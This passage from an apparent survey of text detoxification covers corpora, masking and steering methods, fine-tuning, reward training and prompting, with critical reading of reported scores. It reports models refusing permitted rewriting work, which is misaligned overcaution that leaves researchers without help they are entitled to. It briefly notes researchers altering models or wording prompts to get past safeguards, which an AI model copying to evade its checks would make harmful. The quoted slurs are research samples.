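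Correcting a draft is quicker than writing from scratch, but the corrector will probably keep much of the draft's phrasing. Because the Hebrew pairs are test references, this could favour competing systems that write like the model that made the drafts. The French approach avoids that problem but makes the score depend on one person's taste. Having several people independently rewrite each comment would address both problems but cost more.

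### Pairs written by models

Researchers have relied much more on language models for training data, where an occasional bad pair does less harm. *DetoxLLM* (2024), for instance, trained on model-written pairs from several platforms. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) produced 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The toxic halves are real comments that people had labelled as toxic. Nine open models wrote the clean halves: two versions each of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Aya Expanse, plus Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Command-R. The models were given a few examples and instructed to write a neutral version with the same meaning.

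Models asked to rewrite insults sometimes refuse, so Moskovskiy and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise refusals, using examples that Gemini and Llama had written on request. They then measured how much each rewrite reduced the toxicity score, as a share of the original score. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which passes their threshold of 0.5.

Finally, they multiplied each rewrite's scores for removal and similarity to the source, and kept the rewrite with the highest product. This lowered the rank of unchanged copies and any refusals the classifier had missed. It also guarded against odder failures, such as the Chinese text Qwen occasionally inserted into its answers. But the ranking can't catch every change of meaning. One published example turns a Russian comment meaning "I'm a man and you're sh*t" into "I'm a man, and you're wrong", which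 replaces an insult with a disagreement.

Moskovskiy and colleagues tested the pairs by training mT0-XL, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, on different sets and comparing the joint scores. The sizes in the table are per language, and the middle row is an average over ten samples.

| Training pairs | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 written by people | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.434 |
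| 400 written by models | 0.463 | 0.416 | 0.478 |
| 4,000 written by models | 0.484 | 0.471 | 0.521 |

The apparent advantage of the model-written pairs at equal size is uncertain. In a second table in the same paper, the human pairs score 0.446 in German and 0.472 in Russian, which almost eliminates the difference at 400 pairs. The German score also varied widely between the ten samples. Moskovskiy and colleagues had chosen the model-written pairs with the same kinds of removal and similarity measures that they used for scoring, which favors those pairs. The gain from having ten times as many pairs is more convincing because it appears in both tables and all three languages.

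In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on the full synthetic set in 59% of cases and the one trained on human pairs in 19%. The model trained on synthetic data also had higher joint scores than any of the eight language models tested with ten examples in the prompt, although all eight had helped write its training data. This is plausible because the filters kept only the best of what those models wrote.

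### Replacing the crowd altogether

SynthDetoxM used classifiers for checking, whereas *LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a single model, GPT-4o-mini, for all three ParaDetox jobs. It wrote each rewrite, judged whether it kept the meaning and judged whether it was still toxic. Yuan and colleagues ran the original ParaDetox sentences through this process, then trained one BART model on the resulting pairs and another on the human pairs. The model trained on machine pairs scored higher on fluency (0.91 against 0.71) but lower on meaning (0.70 against 0.85). That drop in meaning is a serious drawback for a task that depends on keeping it, although Yuan and colleagues describe the two sets as comparable.

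They then applied the process to 11,905 posts that earlier researchers had labelled as hate speech. GPT-4o-mini refused 4,103 of them, and a second prompt recovered 474. The final corpus, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs, one for every post the model rewrote, so the model's own two checks seem to have rejected nothing. In ParaDetox, by contrast, crowd workers rejected many of the rewrites that other workers had submitted. It is unlikely that every rewrite of a hateful post was both faithful and clean, and a checker other than the model that wrote them would be a better safeguard.

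Models do worse at writing the toxic half of each pair. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *&lt;think&gt; So let's replace this phrase with insult... &lt;/think&gt;*, had models add toxicity to the clean sentences from ParaDetox, after altering the models internally so that they wouldn't refuse. On human posts, a BART model trained on the human pairs had a joint score of 0.481, and the best one trained on machine-written toxicity scored 0.459. When the clean sentences came from negative film reviews instead, scores fell as low as 0.322.

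Pletenev and colleagues blame repetitive swearing for the poor training data. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But repetition can't explain the result for film reviews, where the same model used 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, and still produced a poor training set. The main loss there was in meaning, probably because adding abuse to a negative review changed what it meant. Pairing a human-written insult with a machine rewrite avoids both problems, and Pletenev and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pairs trained rewriters about as well as fully human pairs did.

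### What the pairs teach

The training examples in these corpora are mostly single sentences with a rude word in them. The 2024 contest overview by Dementieva and colleagues defines its material as vulgar or profane language, and excludes hateful text that directly insults a person or group. The message may be hostile, but the standard edit is to replace or remove only a few words. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists two parallel corpora that take the surrounding conversation into account, APPDIA and CAPP, but most of the others present each sentence without context.

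The pairs also reflect their writers' habits. ParaDetox workers often corrected spelling and punctuation, made slang more formal and replaced harmless words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model can learn these changes as part of detoxification and then make a plain statement about a murder vaguer. The Italian writers instead tended to preserve the irritation. De Ruvo and colleagues trained an existing multilingual rewriter further on only 240 of the Italian pairs, and it then left in more of the anger. Its similarity to the source rose from 0.900 to 0.942, and its removal score fell from 0.770 to 0.624.

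The choice of posts also affects which insults a model learns to recognise. In the nine-language corpus, comparisons with animals are common insults in Hindi and Amharic, while the most frequent toxic terms in German include "lying press" and a slur against refugees. The German posts came largely from political arguments, and a corpus drawn from gaming forums would presumably contain different insults.

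### Posts and model output

Language models rarely write like the people in these corpora. Their answers often run to several paragraphs of correct, fairly formal prose and seldom contain swearing. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or unable to write explicitly toxic text, even with prompts designed to get it. Unwanted content in their answers is therefore more likely to be a slanted description or an unfair generalisation, which the corpora mostly lack.

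The resemblance is closer for models without safety training, altered models, and answers that quote or imitate a user's abuse. Dementieva and colleagues report that developers have already used ParaDetox to make language models less toxic in English. However, a rewriter's success at removing swearing from a model's output would be little evidence that it could fix a polite but prejudiced paragraph.

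*CausalDetox* (2026) introduces ParaTox, a synthetic set of paired toxic and non-toxic paraphrases. Its toxic sentences come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written attacks on particular groups, and from a collection of implicit hate speech written by people. The message of such sentences is often itself toxic, and Dementieva and colleagues point out that a non-toxic paraphrase can hardly preserve a toxic message. The ParaDetox workers skipped some of their sentences for this reason.

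## Rewriting without pairs: steering a paraphraser and replacing words

Parallel pairs are scarce, but comments labelled as toxic or neutral are plentiful, and Jigsaw alone has released about two million in English. These labels can teach a model to recognize toxic language, but not to say the same thing politely. To rephrase text politely, one family of methods steers a ready-made paraphraser away from toxic words. Another keeps most of the source text and replaces only the suspect words, using a model trained to fill gaps in sentences.

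### Learning from unpaired comments

It's also possible to train a single model on both sets of comments and let it work out the conversion. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, tried this after finding that crowd workers produced few usable pairs. Of 2,500 attempts to rewrite a toxic comment, only 427 gave a rewrite that differed from the original. The training data were about 90,000 toxic and 5.7 million civil sentences from the comment sections of news sites. The model, CAE-T5, learned from two exercises:

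1. Restore a sentence in which a program has hidden 15% of the tokens, given a code that marks it as toxic or civil. This teaches the model to write in either style.
2. Convert a sentence to the other style, then recover the original from the converted version. This penalises lost content, much like the back-translation in Melnyk and colleagues' system.

Crowd workers rated rewrites of 100 toxic comments and judged 13% successful on style, fluency and meaning together, compared with 5% or 6% for four older systems. When Laugier and colleagues checked 100 outputs themselves, 34% contained invented content and 17% continued with unnecessary text. Some outputs reversed the writer's position. A comment calling a post "absolutely the most idiotic" became one calling it "absolutely the most important thing i have read."

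Laugier and colleagues attribute the reversals to the data, in which toxic comments tend to be negative. A model that learns the difference between the two sets will therefore learn to make comments positive as well as polite. The second exercise can't fully prevent this, because a model that always turns "idiotic" into "important" can turn it back.

### Steering a paraphraser

Dale and colleagues avoided some of this problem by dividing the work between two models. In their system, ParaGeDi, a paraphraser proposes each next token, and a second language model adjusts the proposals according to style. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of the next token is

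P(v | h, x, c) ∝ P_LM(v | h, x) × P_D(c | h, v)^w.

Here x is the source text, h is the rewrite so far, v is a candidate token and c is the desired style, in this case neutral. P_LM is the paraphraser's probability for v. P_D is the probability that the text is neutral if v comes next, and the exponent w sets how strongly style counts. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the products to add up to 1.

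Dale and colleagues compute P_D with a version of GPT-2 that they trained on Jigsaw sentences, each starting with a style label. The model estimates how probable a text is under each label, and Bayes' rule converts the two estimates into a probability for each style. If the two styles are equally common and a text is four times as probable under the neutral label, P_D is 0.8.

Strictly speaking, the style term should also depend on the source text. Dale and colleagues dropped this dependence to train the two models separately, the paraphraser on ordinary paraphrases and the style model on labelled sentences. The models only need to share a vocabulary.

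Suppose the source text is "the plan was total crap" and the rewrite so far is "The plan was". The table shows one decoding step with three candidates and invented probabilities. Its last three columns give the final probabilities under different settings.

| Candidate | Paraphraser | Neutral score | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 4, neutral score capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crap | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
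| bad | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| excellent | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

With w = 1, the product for "crap" is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, while "bad" gets 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.192 and becomes the most likely choice. In practice this setting was too weak, and only 56% of ParaGeDi's rewrites were neutral. A larger w removes more rude words, but it also favours the most reliably polite word, which in this example is "excellent" and reverses the claim.

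Dale and colleagues' solution is the cap in the last column, which gives "bad" and "excellent" the same style score, so the choice between them depends on the paraphraser. The system still penalises rude words but no longer rewards especially polite ones. Removing the cap from the full system raised the share of neutral rewrites from 95% to 99% but lowered similarity to the source from 0.66 to 0.35.

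ParaGeDi writes ten candidate rewrites in this way, and a toxicity classifier picks the least toxic. Without this final choice, 87% were neutral.

### Replacing suspect words

Dale and colleagues' other system, CondBERT, leaves over 80% of the tokens unchanged. It uses BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and works in four steps:

1. A simple toxicity classifier learns a weight for each word, and the normalised weight serves as the word's toxicity score.
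2. The program selects every word that scores above t = max(0.2, s_max / 2), where s_max is the highest score in the sentence.
3. BERT suggests substitutes of one or more words, with a penalty on tokens that have a positive toxicity score.
4. The program ranks the suggestions by how similar their embeddings are to that of the original word.

The threshold t varies by sentence. If three words score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, t is 0.45 and the program replaces the first two. If the highest score is only 0.3, t is 0.2, so the program still replaces that word.

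The penalty in step 3 is essential because BERT chooses words to fit the rest of the sentence, so it often fills a gap in an insulting sentence with another insult. Without the penalty, the share of neutral rewrites fell from 91% to 57%. Allowing substitutes of several words mainly improved fluency, from 0.56 to 0.75.

Ranking by similarity did not improve the joint score, possibly partly because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and so have similar embeddings. For example, the candidates to replace "hate" in "they are all commies who hate the USA" include "disagree with" but also "love".

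Dale and colleagues tested CondBERT and ParaGeDi on the 10,000 most toxic sentences in their Jigsaw test data. Both had a joint score of 0.50, well above the next best system's 0.31. Their human ratings on 200 sentences were also close, at more than 90% for removing toxicity but only about 64% for keeping the meaning. Only 20% of ParaGeDi's rewrites and 14% of CondBERT's were rated perfect, which required full marks from all three annotators on every criterion. The rest fell short mostly because they distorted the meaning.

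### Masking where two models disagree

CondBERT gives a word the same toxicity score in every sentence, so it can miss words that are offensive only in context. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, replaced the word scores with two copies of the language model BART. They trained one, the expert, on a million non-toxic Jigsaw comments and the other, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones.

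MaRCo hides each token of the source text in turn and has both models predict it. The distance between their predictions at position i is

d_i = ½ D_KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ D_KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺),

where P⁺ is the expert's probability distribution over the missing token and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. D_KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(v) log(A(v) / B(v)), summed over the vocabulary, measures how far distribution A is from B. The program divides each distance by the sentence's average and masks the tokens that score above 1.2. Because the threshold is relative, even a harmless sentence will usually get some masks, and the next step has to put the original words back.

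To write the new sentence, MaRCo combines three sets of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

P = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻).

Softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The scores z come from the original BART, which reads the full source text and tends to copy it. The expert and anti-expert compute their scores, z⁺ and z⁻, from the masked version. Hallinan and colleagues set α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to between 4.25 and 5, so avoiding toxic words counts about three times as much as choosing typical neutral ones.

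Suppose an offensive word has z = 8, z⁺ = 1 and z⁻ = 3, while a milder word has 3, 2 and 1.5. With α₂ = 4.25, the offensive word's total is 8 + 1.5 − 12.75 = −3.25 and the milder word's is −0.375, so the milder word is more likely. If the expert and anti-expert had both scored the offensive word 2, its total would have been 2.5 and it would have stayed.

### Tests on microaggressions

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three sets of sentences that were often offensive without using rude words. One set came from a blog where people post microaggressions (small everyday slights against a group), and another came from a Reddit forum on the same subject. The third, DynaHate, contains hate speech written to fool a classifier. The table gives average Perspective scores on the test sets, where lower means less toxic.

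| | Source texts | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions blog | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Microaggressions forum | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| DynaHate | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

MaRCo's lead over CondBERT is small, and CondBERT's rewrites stayed slightly closer to their sources. Perspective is also a weak measure here because it gave even the original microaggressions low scores, missing much of what made them offensive.

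The human comparisons are better evidence. Crowd workers judged MaRCo's rewrite less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. Its lead was larger on the microaggressions than on DynaHate, even though all three systems had learned from openly toxic comments. In "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", only MaRCo replaced "cotton" and so removed the allusion to slavery.

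But the workers judged only toxicity, with an option to flag bad grammar. They were not asked whether the rewrite kept the meaning, so a system could win by dropping the point of the sentence. Hallinan and colleagues present "Just talk like a good person" as a successful rewrite of "Just talk like a white person." The rewrite removes the racial stereotype but makes the advice about how to speak nearly meaningless. PowerTransformer, an earlier system that also masks and reconstructs text, was designed for biased language from the start.

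### Choosing words by explanation

*XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) chooses which tokens to mask by explaining a classifier's decision, since a word on which two models disagree isn't necessarily the one that makes a sentence toxic. It uses DecompX, a method that splits the vectors inside a classifier into the parts that come from each token and follows these parts through to the final decision. This gives a number for each token's contribution to the label "toxic".

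XDetox masks the tokens whose contribution to toxicity exceeds a threshold and refills them with MaRCo's models. It writes three candidates and keeps the one with the lowest total contribution. Its average Perspective score was 0.105 on the microaggressions blog, compared with 0.141 for MaRCo, and 0.197 on DynaHate, compared with 0.261. Similarity to the source was about the same or slightly higher. Without the choice between candidates, the scores were still 0.110 and 0.209, so most of the improvement came from better masks.

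Human judges found a smaller difference. Across the datasets, they preferred XDetox to each rival on toxicity or fluency in 43% to 59% of comparisons, and the rival in 29% to 44%.

XDetox also reached a joint score of 0.69 on ParaDetox without training on any of its pairs, while the model trained on them scored about the same, 0.68. But the human references scored only 0.66, so the measure can't reliably rank systems this good. *Text Detoxification* describes training on ParaDetox pairs as better than unpaired methods for both fluency and faithfulness.

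### Contrastive decoding for training data

In 2026, Shao and colleagues applied the idea of a toxic model to rewriting training data. They prompt a general language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite hateful text in acceptable language. A smaller Qwen model, which they trained on hate speech, steers the rewriting through a form of contrastive decoding, which compares the two models' predictions at each step and lowers the scores of tokens that the smaller model favours.

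The strength of the steering changes from token to token. If δ is the distance between the two models' predictions, the strength is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

For δ = 1, α is about 0.41. The program takes the 41% of the vocabulary that the toxic model scores highest relative to the main model, and subtracts α times the size of the toxic model's logit from each of those tokens' scores. It leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged, whereas ordinary contrastive decoding changes the scores of all plausible tokens and rules out the rest. When the two models make similar predictions, α is close to zero and the steering has almost no effect.

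The system generates three rewrites at each of six temperatures, which control how randomly it chooses tokens. It then picks the one of these 18 rewrites with the highest average score for non-toxicity and similarity to the source.

Shao and colleagues needed only 640 rewritten texts to reduce the share of prompts for which GPT2-XL produced a toxic continuation from 54% to 18%. The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 42%, but in its results table that is the score of the best rival methods. On prompts about disability, which they had left out of the rewritten texts, the share fell from 40% to 19%.

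Steering accounted for much of this effect. With one rewrite per text, training on the output of the prompt alone reduced the share only to 48%, while adding steering reduced it to 26%. The results on other models were less clear. For LLaMA2-7B, the prompt alone reduced the share from 59% to 25%, and the new method reduced it to 16% to 20%, depending on how δ was measured. Ordinary contrastive decoding did slightly better, at 15%.

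The treated GPT2-XL also wrote less varied text, with about half as many distinct word pairs for its length. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 31.8% to 30.8%, but guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. The comparisons don't include a GPT2-XL trained on 640 ordinary harmless texts, which would show how much of the benefit came from rewriting and how much from any extra training on clean language.

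Shao and colleagues found that steering did almost nothing when the main model had 7 billion parameters, and slightly reduced text quality. Jiang and colleagues rewrote 4chan messages by prompting a much larger model, without a toxic model or specialised classifier. A prompt is therefore probably enough for today's strongest models, but steering may still help developers who need to rewrite a large corpus cheaply with a small model.

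### How these methods fail

Word replacement depends on masking the right words. If the mask misses the offensive word, the offence stays, as when CondBERT left "cotton" in place. If the mask covers the words that carry the subject, the model has to fill in a new one. XDetox removed the prejudice from "Isn't AIDS just like a black and gay problem?" but also lost the subject, producing "Isn't it just like a traffic and parking problem?"

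A system can mask the right words and still choose bad substitutes. CondBERT replaced "selfish" with "misunderstood", "racists" with "politicians" and "to troll and harass" with "to try out and help". Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with "An ugly life for an ugly man", which becomes "An amazing life for an ordinary man." The system found the right words to replace but reversed the meaning of the first half of the sentence. It also rewrote a complaint that diversity had ruined the country as a claim that diversity had made the country great.

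Steering a paraphraser can change the whole sentence, so it causes a different kind of error. In one of ParaGeDi's rewrites, a self-described rookie pilot says "I've been a pilot for a while." In another, "i was such an a**hole" became "I was an ad." Dale and colleagues noticed that ParaGeDi often replaced rude words with harmless ones that look similar. This probably happens because long words are split into several tokens, so the decoder can generate the start of a rude word before the style model blocks the rest.

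The 2026 pipeline has similar problems. It rewrote an angry remark about foreigners as "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses the meaning. In another case it replaced a slur for Jews but kept the conspiracy theory, producing "the Jews have taken control." This can happen because the steering penalises toxic tokens, and each word of that sentence is harmless on its own.

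Choosing between several rewrites may not catch these errors if the choice depends on an average. Shao and colleagues' pipeline averages similarity and one minus toxicity, so a rewrite with a toxicity of 0 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.8. It beats a more faithful one with a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.85, which scores 0.775.

*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) needs no pairs and no toxic model. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters writes three versions of each sentence, using separate prompts for a minimal edit, a change of tone and a fuller paraphrase. The same model then scores the versions without information about which prompt produced each one. The system rejects any version that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency, then ranks the rest, giving toxicity the most weight.

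On 100 ParaDetox sentences, a version of this system had a joint score of 0.66, compared with 0.28 for masking listed words. A rewrite counted as clean if it contained no word from a list, and Wang also used a word list to select the test sentences, so the result applies only to explicit toxicity. In an earlier test, the system chose the minimal edit 57% of the time.

Wang also found that repeated revision could undo a good rewrite. In one example, the toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second. The final version of AMEND therefore allows at most one repair, and accepts it only if it reduces toxicity or the number of toxic phrases and still passes the limits on meaning and fluency. Those limits depend on the small model's own judgment of meaning, which Wang did not compare with human ratings.

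## Training a rewriter on pairs and on rewards

A developer who has parallel pairs can train a model directly on them, without steering a paraphraser or masking words. A model can also learn from scores given to its own rewrites. Many developers skip training and prompt a general language model. The TextDetox contests have compared prompted models with trained ones in up to 15 languages.

### Learning from human rewrites

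Supervised fine-tuning starts with a model that already knows a language and trains it further on parallel pairs. The model reads the source text x and predicts the reference y one token at a time. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the reference's token at position t and y_<t stands for the reference tokens before it. The sum runs over the whole reference. A token adds little to the loss if the model gave it a high probability.

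The two sentences in the ParaDetox pair that end in "this moron?" and "this person?" are otherwise identical. A model that tends to copy might give each shared word a probability of 0.95, which adds about 0.05 per word to the loss. If it gives "person" a probability of only 0.02, that word adds 3.9. Training on this pair therefore mostly changes what the model does when it reaches the insult.

This helps explain why 1,000 pairs were nearly enough for BART. In tests by Logacheva and colleagues, BART without fine-tuning copied its inputs almost unchanged, scoring 0.99 for meaning, 0.92 for fluency and 0.01 for removal. It could already reproduce a sentence intact, so it only had to learn which words to change.

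The loss treats the reference as the only right answer. If the reference has "person" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the rest goes to "guy" or to "moron". Training on several human rewrites of each sentence could reduce this problem, but using one per sentence lowered BART's joint score only from 0.68 to 0.65.

### BART against the earlier methods

In a 2022 study by Logacheva and colleagues, the same six researchers rated rewrites by BART and by CondBERT and ParaGeDi, which were both trained without pairs. The table shows the share of rewrites that passed each of the three tests and the share that passed all three.

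| | Removal | Meaning | Fluency | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

BART removed less toxicity than CondBERT or ParaGeDi, but it kept the meaning far better. One source text called the economies of Venezuela and Iraq "still sh*t". CondBERT rewrote this to say they "still exist today", ParaGeDi that they were "still intact", and BART that they "are still bad".

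BART's lead was much smaller on the automatic joint scores, at 0.68 against 0.62 for both CondBERT and ParaGeDi. Across the systems rated, the automatic and human joint scores hardly correlated. Later papers have used this BART model as a standard comparison, often with the same automatic scores, so small differences between their results mean little.

### DetoxLLM

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, asked whether a rewriter would still work on platforms missing from its training data. Their system, DetoxLLM, explains what is wrong with a text before rewriting it, and a separate detector warns the user if the rewrite seems to have changed the meaning. They prepared the data in four steps:

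1. They collected labelled posts from ten datasets, covering platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, Fox News and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and took at most 3,000 from each.
2. ChatGPT wrote a clean version of each toxic post and a toxic version of each harmless one. They worded the prompt to get around its safeguards.
3. Six classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, checked the pairs. A pair stayed only if at least one classifier called the toxic half toxic and all six called the other half clean.
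4. ChatGPT explained in up to three sentences why each toxic text was toxic. It also labelled each pair as having the same meaning or not.

They trained the rewriters only on pairs from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, about 6,700 after filtering, and kept the other platforms for testing.

The main rewriter in *DetoxLLM* is a version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. It explains what is wrong with the source text before rewriting it, so it can use the explanation when choosing its words. In one example, the source text reads "Don't defend the TSA. F**kin thieving r*tards." (The TSA runs airport security in the United States.) The model explains that the text contains a curse word and a personal attack, then writes "Don't support the TSA. They are incredibly frustrating and unprofessional." This removes the insults but also loses the accusation of theft.

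The table gives average automatic scores on the test platforms.

| Model | Training pairs | Removal | Similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | ParaDetox | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| BART | ChatGPT | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| BART | ChatGPT, with explanations | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2 | ParaDetox | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT, with explanations | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

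Explanations helped LLaMA-2 a little and badly hurt the much smaller BART. The ChatGPT pairs improved removal but lowered similarity, probably because ChatGPT tends to rewrite whole sentences where ParaDetox workers changed a word or two. Khondaker and colleagues say DetoxLLM beats the previous state of the art, and it does beat the BART model trained on ParaDetox, but LLaMA-2 trained on the same human pairs had a higher joint score than DetoxLLM. They still prefer DetoxLLM because they consider removal more important than a few extra changes to the text.

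Four fluent English speakers also rated rewrites of 200 texts. Among the texts that could be detoxified, they judged 68% of DetoxLLM's rewrites clean and faithful, compared with 41% for the older BART model trained on ParaDetox. DetoxLLM also correctly handled 12 of 15 test sentences with disguised swear words such as "f#ck", compared with 2 for BART. The human ratings did not include LLaMA-2 trained on ParaDetox, so they don't show which training pairs are better for a model of that size.

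Unlike ParaDetox, DetoxLLM, by Khondaker and colleagues, includes training texts that nobody could clean without changing the meaning. The rewriter still produces a harmless version of such texts, and a detector is meant to flag that the meaning has changed. The detector is a BERT classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 79% for the best detector trained on ordinary paraphrases. The test may have been too easy, because people had written all the faithful rewrites and DetoxLLM had written all the unfaithful ones. A detector could therefore do well partly by telling human writing from DetoxLLM's output.

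### Training on rewards

Reward-based training allows more than one correct rewrite of a text. The model produces a rewrite, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. Scoring how well a rewrite removes the unwanted content and keeps the meaning requires only the source text and the rewrite, so the training texts don't need reference rewrites.

*Text Detoxification* describes a system that uses this reward:

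R = λ × N(y) + S(x, y).

N(y) is a classifier's probability that the rewrite y is non-toxic, S(x, y) is the similarity between the embeddings of the source text and the rewrite, and λ is a weight. The reward does not include fluency.

The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several rewrites of the same text:

1. The model writes four rewrites of a source text, choosing tokens quite randomly so that they differ.
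2. The program calculates each rewrite's reward.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rewrite's advantage, A, which is positive if the rewrite did better than average.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rewrites with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

All the tokens in a rewrite get the same advantage, including any that were poor choices. For each token, training tries to increase

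min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β(r − 1 − log r).

Here r is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model at the start of this stage. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2, making a good token more likely brings no further gain once its probability is 20% higher than at the start. The last term is a penalty, scaled by β, that is zero when r = 1 and grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

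### Choosing the weight

A poorly chosen weight λ can easily give the wrong rewrite the highest reward. The table shows four rewrites of "the plan was total crap", with invented scores and the resulting rewards at different weights.

| Rewrite | N | S | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan was total crap. | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| The plan was really bad. | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.81 | 5.65 | 20.05 |
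| The plan was excellent. | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 5.60 | 20.60 |
| Thank you for sharing. | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 5.20 | 20.20 |

If λ is very small, copying the insult gets the highest reward. If it is very large, the false compliment and the empty pleasantry both beat the faithful rewrite, because the classifier scores blunt criticism as slightly less polite and the weight magnifies the difference. Multiplying the two scores would give 0.10, 0.82, 0.60 and 0.20, which puts the faithful rewrite clearly ahead and requires no weight.

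Comparing rewrites within a group can also temporarily reward bland text. With λ = 5, the four advantages are −1.72, 0.67, 0.64 and 0.41. "Thank you for sharing" gets a positive advantage because the copy scores so much lower. Once the model stops copying, that sentence scores below the group average and training discourages it.

The weight made much less difference in the actual experiments, where *Text Detoxification* tested λ between 1 and 7. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased removal from 0.93 to 0.96 and lowered similarity from 0.85 to 0.82. The model did not end up copying its input or writing pleasantries, probably because it had already learned the task from human pairs and the penalty kept it close to what it had learned. At λ = 7, removal fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the classifier in the reward misses some toxicity that the separate test classifier detects, in which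 case a larger weight would not train the model to remove it.

### A few pairs, then rewards

*Text Detoxification* first trains its system on a random 20% of the ParaDetox training sentences, leaving out pairs with a similarity below 0.5, which leaves 2,011 pairs. It then trains the system with GRPO on all the toxic sentences in the training set, without their references and with λ = 5. The table shows results on the ParaDetox test set for Llama 3.1 8B and the BART model from 2022.

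| | Removal | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Llama, GRPO only | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Llama, all the human pairs | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Llama, 20% of the pairs, then GRPO | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| BART, all the human pairs | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The prompted model refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences, and it still refused 99 after GRPO training on rewards alone. GRPO can only reinforce rewrites that the model already produces, and a model that often refuses or rewrites badly produces few good ones. Training on a few thousand example pairs fixed this.

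The Llama system's lead over BART depends on λ. With λ at 1, 3 or 7, its joint score was between 0.672 and 0.675, just below BART's 0.678. Fluency fell from 0.93 with supervised training on all the pairs to 0.88 with GRPO, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't measure it.

The results on two other collections of toxic text are more persuasive. The Llama model trained with GRPO had joint scores of 0.51 and 0.73, compared with 0.44 and 0.69 for the one trained only on human pairs. A Qwen model's scores rose more, from 0.41 to 0.52 and from 0.66 to 0.71. Training on rewards seems to help most when the new texts differ from the training pairs. But these scores are all automatic, and nobody compared the rewrites by hand.

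### Prompting a general model

A general language model can rewrite a text without task-specific training, unless it refuses. In tests by Khondaker and colleagues, the chat version of LLaMA-2 often apologized and said that the request contained inappropriate language. Because these apologies weren't toxic, the model scored 0.98 for removing toxicity, but its outputs' similarity to the source was only 0.20.

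GPT-3.5 followed instructions more readily. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) prompted it to replace only the offensive words, and the model reached a joint score of 0.70 on ParaDetox without examples. Adding ten human pairs to the prompt, chosen because their toxic halves resembled the input, raised the score to 0.77, well above BART's 0.68. The examples made the model keep more of the text, raising similarity from 0.74 to 0.87. Five randomly chosen pairs worked nearly as well, scoring 0.75.

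They also ran every version of the prompt on each sentence and kept the output with the highest joint score, which raised the average to 0.89. Because the same score both selected and graded these outputs, the 0.77 is a better guide to how well the method works.

### The 2024 contest

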